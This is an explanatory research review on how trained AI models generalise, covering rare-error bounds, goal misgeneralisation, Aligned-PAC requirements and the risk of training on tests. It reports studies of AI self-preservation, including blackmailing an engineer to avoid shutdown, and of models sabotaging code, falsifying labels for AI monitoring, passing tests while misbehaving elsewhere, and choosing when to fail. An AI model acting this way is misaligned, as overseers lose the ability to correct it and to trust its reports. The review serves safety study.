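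Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training a model to claim sentience strengthened its tendency towards self-preservation. Cooperation training also lowered agreeableness and caring, although human psychology would suggest that a cooperative character has both traits. Developers cannot assume that training on a benign trait leaves harmful ones unchanged, and Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning.

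The difference between training methods is a problem for a strong version of the persona account. If strengthening a trait simply selected a character who has it, the other traits should change in much the same way whatever the method. But the spillover from fine-tuning on examples was more similar to the spillover from the same method on a different model (0.71) than to the spillover from reinforcement learning on the same trait (0.42). A weaker version is still possible, because example answers and a model's own rewarded answers may be evidence for different characters who share the trait. Hunter and colleagues similarly call the persona model "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive, and point out that it does not explain the method's influence.

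### Which explanations make predictions

Domingues and colleagues observe that the explanations make competing predictions, but each rests on different models, data and training methods, so nobody has been able to test them against one another. Hunter and colleagues' forecasting experiment comes closest to a comparison. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 various hypotheses to reason from, including a simplicity bias, the persona account and the geometry of internal representations. The resulting correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory did clearly better than an instruction to use whatever method seemed right. The experiment tests how well Claude can apply the theories rather than whether they are true, but the theories are not yet much use for prediction if they give a capable forecaster no visible advantage.

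Li and colleagues' distance is the strongest candidate for predicting in advance, since anyone can calculate it before fine-tuning. It ranks prompts by expected harm, provided that one already knows the data will cause misalignment. The persona account predicts the kind of change but not its rate. It correctly implies that requesting the bad behaviour in the training prompts should limit the damage, but much of its evidence was known before Marks and colleagues stated it. Its features are more useful as a warning, though only once fine-tuning has taken place. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the usual tests still found no misalignment.

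Soligo and colleagues give the best explanation of why narrow training has broad effects, but they had to train both the narrow and general solutions before they could compare them. Their result supports the prediction that misalignment will also spread after training on similar datasets, unless something in the loss prevents it. We can't use it to predict which other kinds of narrow training have an efficient general solution, or what that solution will be.

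For now, developers learn most about what a dataset will do to a model by first training another model on it. Such a trial can reveal only the behaviour they think to measure. It would have missed the version of emergent misalignment that appears only with a trigger. Similarly, Domingues and colleagues cite work in which, after some attempted cures, models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved in certain contexts.

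## What safety questions need beyond a bound on average error

Besides how often a model will be wrong, a developer needs to know three things before releasing it: how bad its rare errors are, which goal it has learned, and whether the training loss expresses what people want. The developer would also like to predict the model's behaviour before paying to train it. Classical theory contributes something to all four questions, but answering any of them also requires assumptions or measurements from elsewhere.

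### How bad the rare errors are

If a model is wrong once in 10,000 uses, a billion uses will produce about 100,000 errors. A classical bound can guarantee that rate without limiting the harm from a single error. UK AISI contrasts a typo in a hospital discharge note with a recommendation of 100 times the correct dose. The two count equally if every error has a loss of 1.

A loss can take severity into account, but this weakens the guarantee. Suppose a typo costs 1 and a fatal overdose costs 1,000,000. The allowance for sampling error is proportional to the range of the loss, so with a million fresh test cases and 95 per cent confidence it is about

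1,000,000 × √(3.0/2,000,000) ≈ 1,200

per use. That leaves room for one fatal overdose in every 800 or so uses, although a million tests would almost certainly have revealed such a high rate.

Counting the overdoses separately gives a better bound. If a million independent test cases contain no overdoses, the overdose rate is below 3 per million with 95 per cent confidence, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one. But a rate of 3 per million would mean 3,000 overdoses in a billion uses. To lower that limit to one overdose in a billion uses, the developer would need 3 billion test cases without an overdose.

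Making such an error impossible may be easier than measuring how rare it is. UK AISI asks whether developers can restrict what a system can do when it fails. For instance, a separate program could reject every dose above the usual maximum. The guarantee against overdoses would then depend on that program rather than on the model's error rate.

Safety also depends on which inputs the model fails on. The theorems assume that inputs arrive at random, but the inputs on which a model fails can form any pattern. If the errors are independent, running the model three times and taking the majority answer reduces 100,000 errors to about 30. If the model always fails on the same inputs, voting doesn't reduce the errors at all. The research agenda of UK AISI's alignment team considers a worse case, in which an advanced model can choose when to fail. Suppose users ask whether a plan is dangerous in one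 use out of 10,000. A model that lies whenever it gets this question, and is right about everything else, has an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

Some failures of current models are more serious than typos. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for AI monitoring and coached whistleblowers. The case studies show that an error rate can include very different kinds of behaviour, though they cannot establish how often these behaviours occur.

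UK AISI discusses several partial remedies. Developers can keep training a model while people use it, which helps when the inputs change, but the resulting guarantee still covers only average error. They can combine many outputs so that no single answer decides anything important. They can also let the model decline cases where it is unsure, but overseers then see fewer of its answers to hard questions, which are the ones they could learn most from.

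### Which goal the model learned

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and co-authors trained an agent to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. In the same year, Rohin Shah and co-authors reported a similar result with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it was not given. The agent learned to follow an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, although this reduced its reward.

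*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. This can do more harm than incompetence. In a game where the goal is to collect a coin, an agent that falls into the first pit and one that skilfully runs past the coin both score zero, but only the second kind of agent could do much damage in the real world.

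Seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level are like "safe" and "saferous". Both goals succeed on every level of the kind used in training, so a classical bound applies equally to both, and adding more such levels cannot distinguish them. Running to the right takes less information than finding a coin, so a preference for rules that use few features would lead to the wrong goal here, as it might with the water birds.

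Developers who have thought of both goals can add levels that separate them. If the coin lies elsewhere in one level out of 1,000, a sample of 3,000 levels has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such level. However, an agent that always runs to the right still succeeds on 99.9 per cent of the levels. A learning method that favours a simple solution over a slightly more accurate one, like Bayesian learning in singular learning theory, might still produce that agent.

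More recent experiments on language models suggest that developers can influence the preference itself. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values their developers intended, after pre-training and before fine-tuning. Two models fine-tuned on the same examples, which were consistent with both sets of values, could end up with different values depending on the earlier documents.

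*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the same ambiguity in Anthropic's models. It used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In a version about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. Its safety training was consistent with both "behave well" and "behave well as Claude", and the model had apparently learned something in between.

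Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, a model reverts to patterns learned from its pre-training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. To test this, they trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems that behave well. Misbehaviour fell significantly, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail or the other test situations. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why) lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

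These results fit the Bayesian view that when the data cannot separate two rules, the prior determines which one is learned. They also show that developers can change the prior by experiment, whereas classical theory leaves the choice of prior to the user. But nobody can predict from a set of documents which goal a model will learn from them. After training on the constitution, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

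### Whether the loss expresses what people want

In the experiments with the coin and the spheres, the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal. A model can also fail its users because the loss itself is wrong, even if it learns exactly what the loss rewards. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua discuss a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. As with language models, rare failures hardly change the average loss. If a dangerous obstacle appears in one situation out of 10,000, giving equal probability to hitting it and avoiding it adds only 0.00007 nats to the average loss. A slightly better prediction of where people drive in a wide lane would outweigh that, so the model with the lower loss could be the more dangerous driver.

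For most tasks, nobody can write down a single loss that captures everything the user intends. Proving a precisely stated theorem is an exception, because a sound proof checker tests for exactly what the user wants. For the other tasks, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose Aligned-PAC learning, which replaces the single loss with a large collection of specific requirements.

Each requirement is a triple (ℓ, D, τ) of a loss, a data source and a threshold. For the car, one requirement might use the loss "1 for a collision, 0 otherwise", a source that produces only hazardous situations, and a threshold of 0.001. Another might measure how closely the car imitates human drivers on ordinary roads. A model h meets a requirement if its expected loss on D is no higher than τ. If T is a probability distribution over requirements, the aim is to minimise

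P over (ℓ, D, τ) from T [ E over x from D [ ℓ(h, x) ] > τ ]

which is the probability that h violates a requirement drawn at random. Once the model meets a requirement, doing even better on it earns nothing, so better lane-keeping cannot make up for collisions. It also no longer matters how rare hazards are on ordinary roads, because they have their own data source.

In a more general version, the score for each requirement can be any function of the expected loss and the threshold. Ordinary PAC learning is the special case where T contains only one requirement and the score is the expected loss itself, so the aim is to minimise the risk.

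Developers train a model on some of the requirements and want to know whether it also meets others from the same family. The framework's validation theorem shows how many tests this takes. The score is now the squared excess, (expected loss − τ)², or zero if the model meets the requirement, with all losses and thresholds between 0 and 1. The quantity to estimate is the average score over the whole family minus the average score over the training requirements. To estimate it to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to test

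N = 8 log(4/δ)/ε²

fresh requirements with k = 1/ε examples each, and to repeat the process with N requirements drawn from the training set (rounding N and k up). For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is 3,506 and k is 10. The total is 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

The numbers account for two sources of error. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average over 3,506 requirements is probably within 0.025 of the average over the whole family. Testing each requirement on only ten examples also introduces a bias, because a model exactly at its threshold will sometimes appear to exceed it by chance, and the times it appears to do better don't offset this. With k examples per requirement, the bias is at most 1/(4k), which is 0.025 for ten examples. Each of the two averages is therefore off by at most 0.05, and their difference by at most 0.1. These bounds don't depend on the size of the model, because the developer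 fixes the model before drawing the tests.

An accuracy of 0.1 is quite coarse. A model that fails completely on one requirement in ten, with thresholds near zero, has an average squared excess of about 0.1, so an estimated gap of zero would not rule out such a model. With ε = 0.01, the method needs about 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give another estimator for which the number of examples grows only as 1/ε², and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. But with the constants in their proof, it needs fewer examples than the first method only when ε is below about 0.0015.

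Checking that a model passes takes fewer examples than measuring the gap. Suppose a developer tests 60 random requirements on 35 examples each, 2,100 in total, and accepts the model only if it passes all of them. A model whose error exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over a tenth of the requirements would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. But a margin of 0.1 is far too wide for a requirement about fatal errors. By the same formula, a margin of 0.0001 would take about 35 million examples for each requirement, so the problem of rare errors remains.

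All these guarantees depend on T. The requirements must be independent draws from a family that represents what people want. If the family contains a thousand variations on polite wording and nothing about fraud, a model can pass every test and still help with fraud. The framework removes the need for a single perfect loss, but the classical condition on the source of the examples now applies to the source of the requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge this limit. They suggest using an AI agent to write the requirements, but warn that the agent might share blind spots with the model being tested.

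They also leave open how many requirements a model must be trained on to meet new ones. Their training method repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements that the model still violates. Under strong assumptions about the optimiser, it produces a set of models that meets all the training requirements when one model is picked at random for each use. Whether the set also meets unseen requirements is the original generalisation problem again, and for large networks the available complexity measures are no more helpful here than they were before.

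### Training on the test

Anthropic's experiments show why held-out requirements matter. Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce blackmail and similar misbehaviour by generating thousands of dilemmas like those in the tests and training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

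They then generated new answers to such dilemmas with extra instructions, for example to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still refused in every transcript, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of its choice. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger dataset lowered it to about 1 per cent. A loss that recorded only whether the assistant refused would have been the same for the original and the new transcripts.

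Three million tokens of a very different dataset matched the result of about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. In this dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution. The quality of the answers was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

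The datasets differed more clearly in separate audits, which covered a broader range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misalignment on these held-out measures, while the model trained to give advice did best overall. Released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was never trained on such dilemmas.

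In the terms of Aligned-PAC, training on dilemmas that resembled the test turned a held-out requirement into a training requirement. The model's score on that requirement improved but no longer indicated how it would do on other requirements. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without much reducing it.

They attribute the success of the advice data to its teaching the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. The comparison of the original and new refusals supports this explanation for the test score. The evidence from the audits is less clear, because the larger set of test-like dilemmas also contained reasoned refusals. Something else about the advice data, such as its variety or its distance from the tests, may have helped it generalise. Variety did help in ordinary chat training, where adding unused tools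 and more complex system prompts improved results on the same tests by a small but significant amount.

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This does not contradict the earlier results, which include both training that carried over and training that did not, but it suggests that the successes of May had not become typical by December.

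Other evidence from 2026 is also mixed. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that safety classifiers often miss kinds of failure absent from their training data. But in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, and the best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. All ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the result does not cover failures that nobody has learned to measure.

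A theory of generalisation would have to explain why emergent misalignment spreads so easily while good behaviour often stays narrow. A preference for general rules does not explain this difference, because "behave well" is as general a rule as "do harm".

### Forecasting behaviour before training

For a small class of rules, classical theory can bound the generalisation gap before training starts. For large networks, such bounds are vacuous, and compression bounds can be computed only after training. Scaling laws predict a model's loss before training, but they don't predict how it will behave.

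UK AISI would like theorists to forecast, for example, when a model is likely to develop a tendency to scheme, or which learning-rate schedule would push it towards harmful behaviour. Developers could then intervene before any harm occurred and before they had spent the money on training. At present, most explanations of failures on unfamiliar inputs are given only after the failure. One such failure is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". Saying that the model "latched onto a brittle shortcut" describes the failure but would not have helped anyone predict it. UK AISI therefore asks for the simplest artificial settings in which a given failure is the most probable result of training.

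Even a good theory might give only probabilities. According to the agenda, training runs with identical architectures can reach qualitatively different solutions, and Wen and colleagues saw large swings between neighbouring checkpoints of a single run. A forecast would then have to account for the random choices made in training and for when training stops.

The effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict even when the data are simple. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, describes models trained on liberal and conservative conversations. The models' opinions shifted less on questions further from the training subjects, but the training still affected a separate test of gender bias. Kutasov and colleagues were surprised by several of their own results and say that gaps in their understanding limit their ability to predict how the methods will work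 in new settings. Lindsey's team hopes that studying models' internal workings will help developers anticipate the effects of training.

Classical theory can help evaluate forecasts of fine-tuning results. Suppose someone chooses a forecasting method in advance and tests it on 200 fine-tuning runs, with datasets drawn at random from a large collection. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of correct forecasts is within about 10 percentage points of the method's long-run success rate on that collection, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound holds whether the method relies on a theory of simplicity, on internal features or on guesswork. But 200 runs are affordable only for small models, and the next large model is not a random draw from a collection of earlier ones, so a separate argument is needed that what held for the small models will hold for it too.

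### Experiments or guarantees

Researchers disagree about what to work on first. *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a research agenda, gives priority to experiments on how language models generalise. It argues that developers will never be able to train a model on every context in which it will be used. It also argues that they cannot easily remove some kinds of misalignment by selecting for good behaviour, because a misaligned model may behave well in training. Safety may then depend on whether training tends to produce aligned models. The agenda aims to identify all the influences on how a model generalises, and then to control them.

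Developers already measure their models extensively. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers look for failures, and it discusses the shortcomings of each. A science of generalisation would connect these measurements to the training choices that produced the measured behaviour. Its findings might resemble the table of spillovers between traits, but show causes instead of correlations.

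UK AISI's alignment team believes that experiments on current models may provide too little evidence for the safety of much more capable ones, and that a full formal proof of safety may be unrealistic. As a compromise, it proposes an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a training process will produce a system with some desired property if the process has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. Other evidence must then show that real training comes close to this ideal.

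The team's main example is debate, a training game designed so that honest and accurate answers win. To conclude that the resulting system is safe, a developer would have to defend four claims: that the system has learned to play well, that the game rewards correct answers, that the system will behave similarly in use, and that being right most of the time is enough. Mathematics can contribute most to the second claim, but even that one is not secure, because in some versions of debate a dishonest argument is far easier to construct than to refute. Classical theory is weakest on the subjects of the other three, which are what optimisation finds, inputs from a new source, and rare errors.

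The two programmes therefore overlap more than their priorities suggest, and UK AISI itself plans experiments to test its theoretical claims. Experiments should come first in studying which goal a model learns, because no theorem can settle the question without an assumption about which goals training tends to produce, and only trained models can provide evidence for that assumption. The argument for guarantees is strongest for rare errors. No feasible number of tests can establish a failure rate of one in a billion, and if a model can choose when to fail, its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.
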